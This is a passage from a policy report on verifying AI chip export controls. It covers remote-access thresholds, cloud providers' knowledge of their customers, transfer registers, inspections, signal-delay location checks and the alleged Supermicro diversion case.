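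Newer chips reach it much sooner. Nvidia's Blackwell B200 performs about 4,500 trillion eight-bit operations a second. Nvidia says Rubin, the processor in its Vera Rubin systems, performs about 35,000 trillion four-bit operations a second in training.

| Chip | Approximate TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 86 |

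A Vera Rubin rack holds 72 of these processors, with a combined TPP of about 10.1 million. A Chinese customer could therefore rent one full rack, but not two, without triggering the licence requirement.

These numbers are far smaller than those in Biden's executive order. Under the same assumptions as before, a customer with 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The remote-access rule therefore covers many customers that could never have trained a reportable model. This is partly deliberate, because BIS wants to limit both the training and the running of advanced models, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

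The two thresholds also measure different things. The order counted the total work in a training run, while TPP measures capacity. A customer that rented 800 H100s for a weekend would have more than 12,000,000 TPP, while one that rented 700 for three years would not, although the second would do far more computing. Capacity is easier to check, since a provider can read it from a contract before the customer has run anything. But Egan and Heim's measure, total operations, is closer to what a customer can achieve.

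### What a provider has to know about its customers

Imagine a cloud company with two data centres in Malaysia. A customer registered in Singapore rents 400 H100s in one and 200 B200s in the other. Their capacity adds up as follows:

(400 × 15,832) + (200 × 36,000) = 13,532,800 TPP

The two sites exceed the threshold only when combined, and their total counts if they are "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The provider's engineers will know whether the sites are linked in this way, but its sales staff, who sign the contracts, may not, so somebody has to combine the two groups' records.

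The provider then has to find out who owns the Singapore customer. If the ultimate parent is Chinese, the customer is over the limit. If it isn't, the provider still has to check whether the customer is renting on someone else's behalf, because the rule covers indirect access and compute supplied "to or for" a Chinese company. A Singapore reseller with no Chinese owner could give a client in Shenzhen access to all 600 chips. To rule that out, the provider needs the reseller's customer list or, as much weaker evidence, a contractual promise.

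It may also need to add customers together. The rule's summary refers to compute for "companies", while the explanation that follows refers to "an entity". Ten unrelated Chinese customers with 100 H100s each would exceed the threshold together but fall well below it individually. Morrison Foerster lists how aggregation would work as a key issue for companies to raise in their comments, and a worked example from BIS would help settle it.

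Because recommender systems are exempt, the need for a licence also depends on how the chips are used. A Chinese shopping company with 2,000 chips needs no licence if the chips only suggest products to shoppers, but it needs one if they train a general language model. To determine the use, the provider has the customer's word and possibly some technical evidence, though it is hard to establish how well providers can identify workloads.

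Except for that last item, the provider mostly needs commercial information, including a legal name, an ownership chart and a count of chips by type and site. Banks routinely collect this kind of ownership information, but ownership records in some countries are poor or secret. In an October 2025 letter, Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, asked the Commerce Department to help Malaysia screen the real owners of its many new data-centre companies (Senator Cotton's office, 2025). If the Malaysian government needs help to find out who owns a company in Malaysia, a cloud provider's compliance department will struggle too.

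### Notifying BIS when chips move

All these rules attach duties to an export, a training run or a customer. Researchers who study chip smuggling have proposed attaching a duty to the chip itself, so that BIS would receive a notice whenever an advanced chip changed owner or location. Vehicle registration works similarly. The seller reports the sale, the buyer registers the car, and the police can look up who should have it.

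For chips, Nvidia or a server maker would file the serial numbers at the first sale. Each later seller and buyer would report the transfer separately. If a distributor reported selling 50 servers to a company in Jakarta and that company reported receiving 30, BIS would know within weeks that 20 were unaccounted for. At present, each company keeps its own invoice, and nobody may ever compare the two.

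The November rule partly does this in the five countries it singles out, where reselling chips to a foreign company requires a licence even if the chips stay in the country. But when a company moves its own servers to another town, the user and the use usually stay the same, so the move may not count as a transfer under export law. In other countries, two companies that need no licence can resell chips to each other without reporting it.

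Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that the authorities were struggling to enforce the new American rules because they lacked proper records of chip customers in the country. Malaysia has asked the United States for the importers' names, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). American officials should now be receiving many of those names, so the immediate remedy may be for the United States to share them. A transfer register would help when an importer later resells the servers.

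The paperwork looks manageable. The register would need about 111,000 first-sale entries a quarter, based on a deliberately low estimate of 890,000 Nvidia chips and eight chips per server, and large cloud companies could file most of them in bulk. By comparison, American states record tens of millions of vehicle sales a year. Smugglers would not report a sale to China, but they would have to explain where the servers went or lie to BIS in writing, which is easier to prosecute than a failure to notice where a buyer took them.

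### Cost, privacy and split accounts

The November rule has already been expensive. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) relays reports that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips and that banks have paused loans for related projects. Their research firm, SemiAnalysis, counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Patel and colleagues support some restrictions on China but warn that badly designed ones damage American interests.

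Most of that $12.58 billion probably comes from business that is forbidden, or delayed while companies wait to learn whether BIS will allow it, so the figure is a poor guide to the cost of reporting. A duty only to report would cost companies mainly staff time and software, and a threshold helps keep that cost manageable. At an assumed rent of $2.50 per chip-hour, 758 H100s cost about $17 million a year, and a provider can afford to research the ownership of a customer that spends that much. The burden would still be heavier for a small neocloud than for Microsoft, which already has lawyers and compliance systems for this work. To limit the burden, Egan and Heim proposed designing the scheme jointly with industry, which should reduce needless paperwork but also gives the companies a say in how much the government asks for.

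Egan and Heim argue that their approach requires no sacrifice of privacy because a provider already has the usage figures it needs. That is persuasive for record keeping but less so for reporting, which passes those figures to the government. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of oversight could affect American providers' ability to sell abroad, including to public bodies. The best protection is to limit the reports to names, owners and totals, and to require them only for customers above a threshold or with a high-risk profile. An American law could set these limits for American companies, but it couldn't reassure a French ministry that doesn't want Washington to know how much computing it buys.

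Splitting use among several companies is the hardest problem because the obvious remedy, checking smaller customers, worsens the other two problems, cost and privacy. A Chinese developer could set up ten companies, each renting 76 H100s from the same provider. Together they would have 760 chips, two more than the number that triggers the licence requirement. To notice, the provider would have to research the owners of every customer with 76 chips, and the developer could respond by setting up 20 companies with 38 each. Each time the provider lowers the threshold for checks, it has to check more honest customers, which raises costs and puts more private information in its files.

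Splitting a training run across unconnected accounts or distant sites also usually slows it down, because chips that train one model together have to exchange data constantly. This slowdown protects a threshold for training quite well, but it does much less to protect a threshold for running finished models, since a developer can put a separate copy in each account and the copies hardly need to communicate.

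Even a careful provider can't see a developer's total use if the developer divides it among several providers. Three unrelated cloud companies could each rent 700 H100s to the same Chinese customer. Their data centres aren't linked, so each company would be below the threshold, although the customer would have 2,100 chips. Egan and Heim recognised this danger and called for providers to cooperate and for official guidance on how competitors could share customer information without breaking antitrust law. It would be simpler for each provider to report its larger customers to BIS, which could add up the totals without showing any company its rivals' lists. The November rule has no general requirement to report customers below the threshold.

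A Chinese company can also use chips inside the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that it may lawfully build a data centre there and operate it from abroad. The remote-access rule applies to exports and overseas transfers, so it doesn't cover chips that never left the country. The two designs that began with Biden's executive order would have closed part of this gap. The January 2024 proposal would have required American providers to identify Chinese companies that rented from them, and the other design would have required a Chinese company that built a large enough cluster to report the cluster's location and power.

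## The case for public means of checking

Even when reporting is mandatory, companies write the reports themselves. A transfer register would reveal when a buyer's and a seller's notices disagree, but not when the two collude. They could both report a sale of 50 servers in Jakarta while the servers were on a ship to Shenzhen. Some people therefore want the government to get at least some of its information from sources other than the companies it oversees.

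Public checking would still require reporting. An inspector needs a list to check the servers against, and measuring a chip's location is of little use unless someone knows where the chip should be.

### How the United States came to collect its own energy data

The closest precedent is the oil shortage of the 1970s. In October 1973, Arab exporters stopped selling oil to the United States, and the average price of crude rose from $3.58 a barrel in 1972 to $9.07 in 1974. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Energy Information Administration* (2020), eight federal agencies collected energy data in 1970, but most of what the government published was between a month and a year out of date. Large oil companies supplied their figures voluntarily. Officials couldn't tell how severe the shortage was or where it was worst, and rumours spread that full tankers were waiting offshore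 for prices to rise. S. David Freeman, who ran an energy project at the Ford Foundation, told senators that the government was "woefully ignorant of basic energy facts" and had no source for its estimates except the industry.

Two people who later worked at the agency Congress created describe the distrust differently. John Conti told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that everybody was sceptical of figures from companies with their own interests at stake. Adam Sieminski, a former head of the agency, said in an interview for Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy that nobody really thought the industry was manipulating its data. If Sieminski is right, the numbers may have been honest, but the voluntary system still failed because nobody outside the industry could show that they were.

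Congress acted in stages. A 1974 law let energy officials demand reports and issue subpoenas, a 1976 law protected their statisticians from political interference, and a 1977 law set up the Energy Information Administration (EIA) with both sets of powers. The EIA can:

- require companies to answer its questions, under oath if necessary;
- enter business premises to inspect energy stocks and records;
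- obtain energy data that other federal agencies hold, with some exceptions;
- publish its statistics without any other official's approval.

It also has to protect trade secrets, and companies can ask it to withhold proprietary figures. Some oil companies supported mandatory reporting. A Gulf Oil executive told senators in 1974 that it was the only way to fill the gaps in petroleum data, and an Exxon vice president wanted energy statistics that people would trust as much as the employment figures. A company under suspicion benefits from figures the public believes, and Nvidia is now in a similar position over chip smuggling.

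However, the EIA is a better precedent for compulsory reporting than for doing without companies' reports, since it still gets most of its domestic data from surveys that energy companies fill in. It differs from an office that only collects forms in that its staff can inspect energy stocks in person and no minister can hold back the results.

The power of entry also stops at the border. An EIA official can inspect a tank farm in Texas, but an American official can't enter a data centre in Malaysia without the Malaysian government's agreement. The United States needs other kinds of evidence about exported chips.

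### Customs and procurement records

Chips leave traces in other countries' trade data and in the contracts of public bodies that buy them. *Covert Compute* (C4ADS, 2026), a report by a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, used both sources. It found Chinese government records showing that universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. They bought the chips as part of larger contracts, and most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. Trade data from Southeast Asia showed 50 shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and mainland China. The report also traced the ownership of Megaspeed, whose ultimate owners may have ties to China.

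These findings are firm, but they cover small quantities. The average shipment was worth $268,000, roughly the price of one eight-chip server. C4ADS says its totals almost certainly understate the trade, since it counted only chips named in a document. Its search would have missed a contract that listed only "computing equipment."

Other researchers have searched the same kind of record on a larger scale. C4ADS (2024) reviewed more than 100,000 procurement documents for an earlier New York Times investigation and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers. In *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, Costello (2026) drew on more than 3,800 Chinese military and government records and found a network of 374 companies. Costello's publisher, WireScreen, sells this sort of data, so it has an interest in showing that the data is valuable. Some procurement documents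 are only requests for bids, which show what an army unit wanted to buy, not what arrived. China could also stop publishing them.

Shipping records can reveal much larger flows. According to Asia Times, The New York Times used thousands of them to establish that Aivres, a Californian server maker owned by the Chinese company Inspur, exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. The records covered what moved and where, but to find that the servers ultimately served Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Alibaba, the New York Times reporters also needed supply contracts, visits to sites in three regions and interviews with more than a dozen people.

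Shippers fill in customs forms themselves, but a customs officer can open the crate, and two countries' records of the same shipment can contradict each other. A false form is therefore riskier than a false entry in a company's own files.

### Estimating what nobody recorded

Every record misses some smuggling, so researchers have tried to estimate the total. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates it in two ways. It gives the total in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100.

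The first estimate covers chips diverted from lawful supply chains. Epoch AI added up the cases alleged in indictments and news reports, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It then lowered the total to account for allegations that may be false and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. The second estimate covers resale inside China and multiplies the likely number of sellers by the likely volume each one handled. Combining the two gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, or about a third of China's total computing power, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

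Most of that range comes from one unknown, the share of smuggling that comes to light. Epoch AI assumes that it lies between 10% and 80%. Ignoring its other adjustments, the effect on 300,000 detected H100-equivalents is easy to see:

300,000 ÷ 0.8 = 375,000

300,000 ÷ 0.1 = 3,000,000

Epoch AI's middle value of 25% draws on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the rate for chips. The estimate still helps a government decide how much to spend on enforcement, since even the low end is a large quantity. But an investigator can't use it to decide which warehouse to visit, and much of its evidence comes from the government's own indictments.

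### Satellite images and electricity

A large data centre is hard to hide because it needs a big building, a substation and cooling equipment, much of which sits on the roof or beside the walls. The data-centre estimates listed in Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) combine satellite images with building permits and companies' statements. Analysts identify the cooling units in an image, work out how much heat the units can remove, and infer how much power the computers inside can use. Repeated images also show whether an announced site is under construction. Epoch AI's separate estimates of chip sales rely more on company revenue and prices, so the analysis is independent but most of the information comes from the industry.

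Converting power into chips introduces a large error. Assume that an H100, with its share of the server and cooling, needs 1.5 kilowatts and a B200 needs 2.1. A 100-megawatt site could then hold either of these:

100,000 kW ÷ 1.5 kW ≈ 67,000 H100s

100,000 kW ÷ 2.1 kW ≈ 48,000 B200s

The site with B200s would have about 60% more computing power, measured in TPP, but the two sites might look the same from above. An image also can't show whether a hall is full of chips or still empty.

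Electricity meters help with that second problem because they measure how much power a site uses. The utility that owns the meter has little reason to hide the reading, and a regulator can often demand it. If a site reported 10,000 idle chips but drew enough power for 10,000 busy ones, the reading would give a regulator reason to question the report. But these meters don't record power that the site generates for itself, and where several tenants share a building, the utility may see only one total.

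Neither satellites nor meters work well at the scale of the remote-access rule. On the same assumption, the 758 H100s that trigger its licence requirement would need about 1.1 megawatts, which an ordinary commercial building can supply. They are better suited to energy planning and to finding the very large sites where companies train the strongest models.

### Inspectors and informants

An end-use check is an official visit to confirm that exported goods are where the exporter declared. It gives the most direct evidence of a chip's location. Inspectors read serial numbers from the servers and compare them with the export file. If two inspectors can read 500 servers in a day, they can cover a 4,000-chip data centre in one visit. Choosing the right site, getting permission from the host government and travelling there take longer.

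A visit establishes where the servers were that day. If the owner knows the date in advance, it can borrow servers or bring its own back. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that a bill before Congress calls for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the objection is sound. A video inspection avoids the journey but is easier to fake, possibly with AI-generated footage, as *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, warns. IAPS would reserve physical visits for high-risk exports.

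Informants can reveal what an inspector can't see, such as who really owns a buyer or what its staff have agreed to hide. Another bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would pay people who report export violations between 10 and 30 percent of the resulting fines. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* explains that the sponsors of this bill modelled it on the Securities and Exchange Commission's rewards for tips about financial crime. A $50 million fine would bring the informant between $5 million and $15 million, a strong incentive for someone like an accountant at a server maker to report a violation.

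The scheme works only when there is a fine to share. A shell company in Hong Kong with no assets in America may never pay one, so its employees would have little to gain. Rewards should therefore work best against American companies and their foreign partners, whose money the government can reach.

### What the delay of a signal proves

Location verification uses technical methods to confirm roughly where a chip is after it is sold. Instead of satellite positioning, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends a method based on signal delay, which is less precise but harder to fake.

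A server at a known address, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns it, and the landmark measures the time taken. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second, and the signal has to go out and back, so the distance can't be more than speed multiplied by time, divided by two. For a 10-millisecond round trip:

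200,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

A cautious regulator would use a higher speed, because radio signals travel through air at nearly 300,000 km per second and a determined smuggler might build a radio link that is faster than fibre.

| Round trip | Maximum distance through fibre | Maximum distance at the speed of light |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 100 km | 150 km |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
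| 20 milliseconds | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |

Suppose an export file lists a chip as being in Kuala Lumpur, and the chip responds to a landmark server in Singapore in 10 milliseconds. The chip can't be in Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, because Hainan is about 2,000 km from Singapore and a signal couldn't make the round trip in that time even at the speed of light. But the chip could be in Kuala Lumpur, Jakarta or southern Thailand, which are all within 1,000 km of Singapore. Using landmark servers in several cities would narrow the area but wouldn't identify the building.

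The result is one-sided because cables bend, networks get congested, and chips take time to sign their replies. These delays make a chip seem further away than it is, and nothing can make it seem closer, because no signal travels faster than light. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is not in China, but one slow reply can't prove that it is, because the network might just have been busy. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald, who has studied the method, says officials "can rule out that the chip is further away".

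The method is also much stronger for Malaysia or Brazil than for northern Vietnam. Hanoi is about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there could exclude China only if the round trip took less than a millisecond, which leaves almost no time for the chip to sign.

A smuggler could also fake the chip's identity by extracting its secret key and putting it in a decoy near the landmark. The decoy would respond to location checks while the real chip worked in Shenzhen. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small tests. Disconnecting the chip is simpler, but when it stopped responding, investigators would still have its serial number and last known owner.

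Even a perfect location test wouldn't detect remote access. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 BIS was trying to map how Chinese companies rent chips abroad. The timing signals used to test location could not have provided that information.

### Who has to run the test

A location test based on signal delays works the same way whoever owns the landmark servers, but ownership affects how far the results can be trusted as evidence. Nvidia already uses signal delays in Fleet Intelligence, and the results go to Nvidia and its customers first. For the test to be independent, someone other than the chipmaker and the chip's owner has to operate the landmarks, keep the list of declared locations and receive failed results directly. Otherwise, the company being checked can attribute a missed reply to a network fault and not report it.

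*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. It also recommends that a single body know the intended location of every chip, however many times the chip changes hands. That body could be BIS, a trusted third party or the chip designers. Choosing the chip designers would put the most important record back with Nvidia, even if somebody else ran the servers.

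Governments would still depend partly on Nvidia in any version, because it writes the firmware that responds to the signal and issues the certificates that identify each chip. A regulator would want outside experts to examine both.

Congress may choose a less independent arrangement. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a mechanism for verifying their location, and Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company attestations and signal timing as the options. An attestation is another statement from the company. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, explains that companies, not the government, would hold the location data. A version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year after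 enactment to impose the requirement, so the independence of the checks would depend largely on which mechanism the department chose.

Lawmakers are considering adding the bill to the annual defence act. On December 3, Tim Scott signalled support for a group of chip measures that members of the Senate Banking Committee want in the act, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

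### How CSET compared the methods

CSET assessed whether physical inspections, inspections by mail, video inspections, inventory software and several forms of geolocation were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and geolocation by signal timing met all four criteria. The other methods fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability.

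The researchers then modelled the cost of those two methods, and the number of diverted chips each would find, in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the study, told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing did. This result strongly favours signal timing, but every scenario relies on assumptions about how smugglers behave, which nobody has measured. CSET would still pay for a few inspections, because somebody has to visit the site when a chip gives a suspicious reply.

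Overall, the paper expects location verification to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", but says that its serious shortcomings have received too little attention. The paper proposes letting companies try different methods at first, and BIS could make the best ones compulsory after a test period. This lowers the risk of writing a bad technical standard into law, but leaves the choice of method with industry for longer.

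### Cost, staff and intrusion

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says that Nvidia's representatives privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when journalists asked about it. Nvidia has since released Fleet Intelligence, a product that does something similar, which is better evidence that the method works.

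The landmarks themselves look cheap. Transformer gives an estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each a year, for an annual total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million. If Nvidia sells at least 890,000 data-centre chips a quarter, the higher total is less than $4 for each chip sold in a year. The estimate excludes the cost of updating firmware, securing the system and investigating its results.

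BIS would struggle to investigate alerts. If it tracked a million exported chips and 1% of them failed to reply in a given week because of maintenance or network faults, it would receive 10,000 alerts, from chips in at least 1,250 servers, even without any smuggling. It would have to resolve nearly all of them by software or by writing to the owners, and send inspectors to only a few sites.

BIS had $87 million for enforcement in fiscal 2025, which has to cover every product under its controls, not only AI chips. The EIA, by comparison, had $126.8 million and the equivalent of 359 full-time staff in 2020, mainly to collect and analyse data. CSET's *Trump’s AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) summarises an April Bloomberg article on staff shortages and licensing delays at BIS. According to *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), the bureau has since put more emphasis on enforcement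 and engaged less with industry. That shift may free some staff for checks, but BIS could also lose some of the company tips it uses to find smugglers. New sources of evidence would be of little use without more investigators to act on them.

The objection about intrusion applies more to inspections than to signal tests. A signal test gives the regulator a serial number and a rough distance, which is less than a cloud provider knows about any of its customers. Someone inspecting a data centre in person learns much more. In response to Nvidia's worry about kill switches, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the Chip Security Act forbids them. But the clause it quotes only bars people from interpreting the bill as requiring them, which is less reassuring than a direct ban would be.

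Foreign buyers may object even to a harmless test if an American agency runs it. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* warns that built-in oversight could send them to chipmakers in France, Germany, the Netherlands or Israel. The test would be easier to accept if the buyer's government also trusted the operator. Malaysia has asked Washington for help identifying its chip importers, so it has a reason to want the results.

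## How much chipmakers and cloud providers know

Voluntary sharing, compulsory reporting and public checks all depend on companies knowing things about AI chips that governments don't. Companies know some of these things better than others, and the gaps differ between chipmakers and cloud providers. Nvidia knows which chips it has made but often doesn't know where they went. A cloud company knows where its own machines are but may not know who ultimately uses them or for what.

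### Where the chipmaker loses sight of a chip

Nvidia knows the most about the final customer when it sells directly to a hyperscaler, which buys in bulk for its own data centres and returns for support and the next generation of chips. When Nvidia sells through a server maker such as Dell or Supermicro, how much it learns about the final customer depends on what it asks before releasing the chips.

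Nvidia checks its buyers, at least for larger orders. PBS NewsHour's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) describes a case that Taiwanese prosecutors brought in August against nine people, including an Nvidia manager, over servers with B300 chips, which the United States bars from sale to China. According to the prosecutors, such sales go through a strict review, and company staff must visit any client that buys more than eight servers. They call the manager the "key figure" in authorising the release of the chips, so someone at Nvidia still had to approve the release after manufacturing was finished. Despite the review, 74 servers reached China, while another 56 got no further than Taiwan. Eight of the 74 went through Japan, which may be a coincidence but is also the largest number a client can buy without a visit.

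Nvidia's information about where its servers are can become outdated after delivery. Suppose a company in Madrid buys 100 servers and passes every check. A year later it sells 40 of them to a broker, who sells them to a company in Milan. Neither seller has to send Nvidia a copy of its invoice, and Nvidia's records still list 100 servers in Madrid.

When servers are leased, different companies own and run them from the start. A finance company buys the servers, a neocloud installs and runs them, and the invoice may name only the finance company. When the lease ends, the finance company may sell the servers to a dealer who has never dealt with Nvidia. Repairs make the sales record even less accurate, because replacing a faulty board leaves a server with chips whose serial numbers don't match the original sale.

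Owners contact Nvidia for repairs and technical help, and a request that includes a serial number could reveal that a server is in the wrong country. But Nvidia said it "does not provide any service or support" for diverted systems (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). This policy makes smuggled servers worth less, but it also gives their owners a good reason not to contact Nvidia.

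Caro (2026), in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, argues that Nvidia's business never required it to know where its chips ended up. The company could sell to everyone in the field, and it recorded sales by billing location even when customers billed in Singapore had the goods shipped elsewhere. This is a persuasive description of Nvidia's incentives, though "never" is too strong because the company's larger sales now involve visits to clients. Huang blames a "complicated and vast" supply chain with "sources of leakages". Both explanations can be right, since a complicated chain is hard to follow and Nvidia had little commercial reason to try.

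Huang was more confident in May 2025, when, as Caro recalls, he said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and that buyers monitored themselves carefully. American prosecutors now allege that between late April and mid-May of that year, a single buyer channeled some $510 million of servers with Nvidia chips to China. Huang may have described Nvidia's files accurately. If so, a chipmaker's lack of evidence of diversion is a poor reason to think that its chips are where they should be.

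### Who had which record in the Supermicro case

The $510 million comes from an indictment that federal prosecutors in New York unsealed in March 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* names Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member of an American server maker; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. The prosecutors don't name the server maker, but Supermicro has acknowledged that the case concerns people associated with it.

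The three allegedly arranged for a company in Southeast Asia, "Company-1", to order about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, while the real customers were in China. The servers often went from the United States to the manufacturer's facilities in Taiwan, then to Company-1, and then to China, without a licence for that final shipment.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), while Liaw has pleaded not guilty. A new indictment, announced on December 8 in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), adds another defendant, Shuwei Shao, and links the scheme to Megaspeed. Prosecutors haven't charged Supermicro.

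If the allegations are right, the relevant information was split among several companies. Nvidia would have known how many chips it had sold to Supermicro. Supermicro had the purchase orders, serial numbers, delivery addresses and documents naming Company-1 as the end user. Company-1 knew that the servers were going on to China, and the logistics company that forwarded them needed an address there. Payments passed through banks in New York. Data-centre landlords in the region could have confirmed whether Company-1 rented space from them. BIS would naturally have gone first to Supermicro, which had the most paperwork, but those documents named the wrong end user.

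Supermicro's compliance staff became suspicious and, as Company-1's orders grew, put holds on shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to remove the holds, and Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor. When Supermicro audited a warehouse in August 2025, the servers there were allegedly non-working replicas, some of which were allegedly shown again at a later Commerce Department inspection.

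One of Supermicro's directors allegedly knew, but the staff whose job was to find out allegedly did not. Its chief executive says the company was deceived. This is a problem for any scheme that relies on asking a company for information, because the answer depends on which employee gives it. A regulator would do better to ask the compliance staff than the sales department, and better still if those staff could reply without a director's approval.

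Simple arithmetic could have tested Company-1's story. Assume that each server cost $300,000 and needed 12 kilowatts, including cooling:

$2.5 billion ÷ $300,000 ≈ 8,300 servers

8,300 × 12 kW ≈ 100,000 kW, or 100 megawatts

Company-1 would have needed one or more very large data centres to run everything it had bought. Prosecutors say the conspirators helped produce false leases to suggest that it had the space. A local grid operator could have said whether Company-1 had enough electricity.

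Some sellers' checks work. Gerut describes another alleged scheme, in which three people ordered 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023, supposedly for a buyer in Thailand. The order failed because of one company's compliance controls. The same people tried to order 500 servers in April 2024, and one of them signed a certificate naming a Thai company as the end user, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, but that order also failed. In a 2023 message, one of the three had written that "they just need more details about your company, customers, revenue". Sellers ordinarily ask for such details, and a false buyer may find it harder to provide them than to sign a form.

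### What a cloud provider can see

A cloud provider keeps the machines it rents out, so its information doesn't go out of date the way a chipmaker's does. It holds four layers of data about each customer, including hardware telemetry, the measurements that machines automatically send about their own condition.

| Layer | Examples | What the provider can work out | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
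| Account data | Name, address, payment method, contract | Who signed up | Who owns the customer, or whom it is acting for |
| Billing and usage data | Type and number of chips, hours rented | The most computing the customer could have done | How hard the chips worked, and on what |
| Hardware telemetry | Power, memory use, traffic between chips | How hard the chips worked, and often the kind of job | What the job was for |
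| Customer content | Code, training data, models, users' requests | Most of what a regulator might ask | Whether the provider can or may look |

Heim and colleagues rate record keeping as "highly feasible" because providers already collect and secure a wide range of data on customers and their activities. They are a little more cautious about verifying customers' identities, but think a provider could do it with a rigorous enough process focused on its largest customers.

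Telemetry can make a bill much more informative. If a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days, it has bought 7.2 million chip-hours. At the H100's peak speed for sixteen-bit operations, the maximum is:

7.2 million × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10^12 ≈ 2.6 × 10^25 operations

Real jobs run chips well below their peak speed. The total was about 1.0 × 10^25 operations if the chips averaged 40% of peak, and about 5 × 10^24 if they averaged 20%. The bill is the same in both cases, and only measurements from the machines can narrow the range.

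Cloud providers see far more when they run the software themselves. Questions sent to a model hosted by Google or Microsoft pass through the provider's systems, whereas a customer that rents only the chips can keep its work largely private. When a hyperscaler trains its own model, it is its own customer, so its staff have all four layers of information. Heim and colleagues note that the most advanced AI research takes place at the hyperscalers or in collaboration with them. The same company can therefore see both the machines and the code for many of the largest training runs.

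### Telling training from running a model

Many proposed rules treat training a model differently from inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. A cloud provider can often tell the two apart without reading anything the customer wrote. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks. The chips compute in step and then pause to exchange results, so their power use tends to rise and fall together. The system also periodically saves a copy of the unfinished model, which sends a burst of data to storage. Inference usually runs on many small groups of chips, with little communication between groups, and demand for it drops when most users are asleep.

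Heim and colleagues describe how a cloud provider can check a customer's statements against how the chips were used. For example, a developer might say that it trained ten small models, each below the reporting threshold. If the chips exchanged data constantly as one group for two months, they probably weren't training ten separate models.

The traffic patterns of training and inference were easier to tell apart when training was mainly pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Developers now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that score well. The chips spend much of their time generating those attempts, which is technically inference, although no outside user sees the output. A company that uses a finished model to write millions of training examples for the next one produces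 a similar pattern. A provider that classified jobs by their traffic could easily misclassify both.

Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms if the jobs it looks for are rare. Suppose that a provider runs 10,000 jobs a month, of which 20 are training runs that a regulator wants to hear about. Its classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest:

20 × 0.95 = 19 correct alerts

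9,980 × 0.02 ≈ 200 false alerts

Filtering jobs by size is the obvious way to reduce false alerts. If only 200 of the jobs use more than 1,000 chips, and those include all 20 training runs, the false alerts fall to about four. Classification is therefore much more practical for monitoring the biggest customers than for monitoring everybody.

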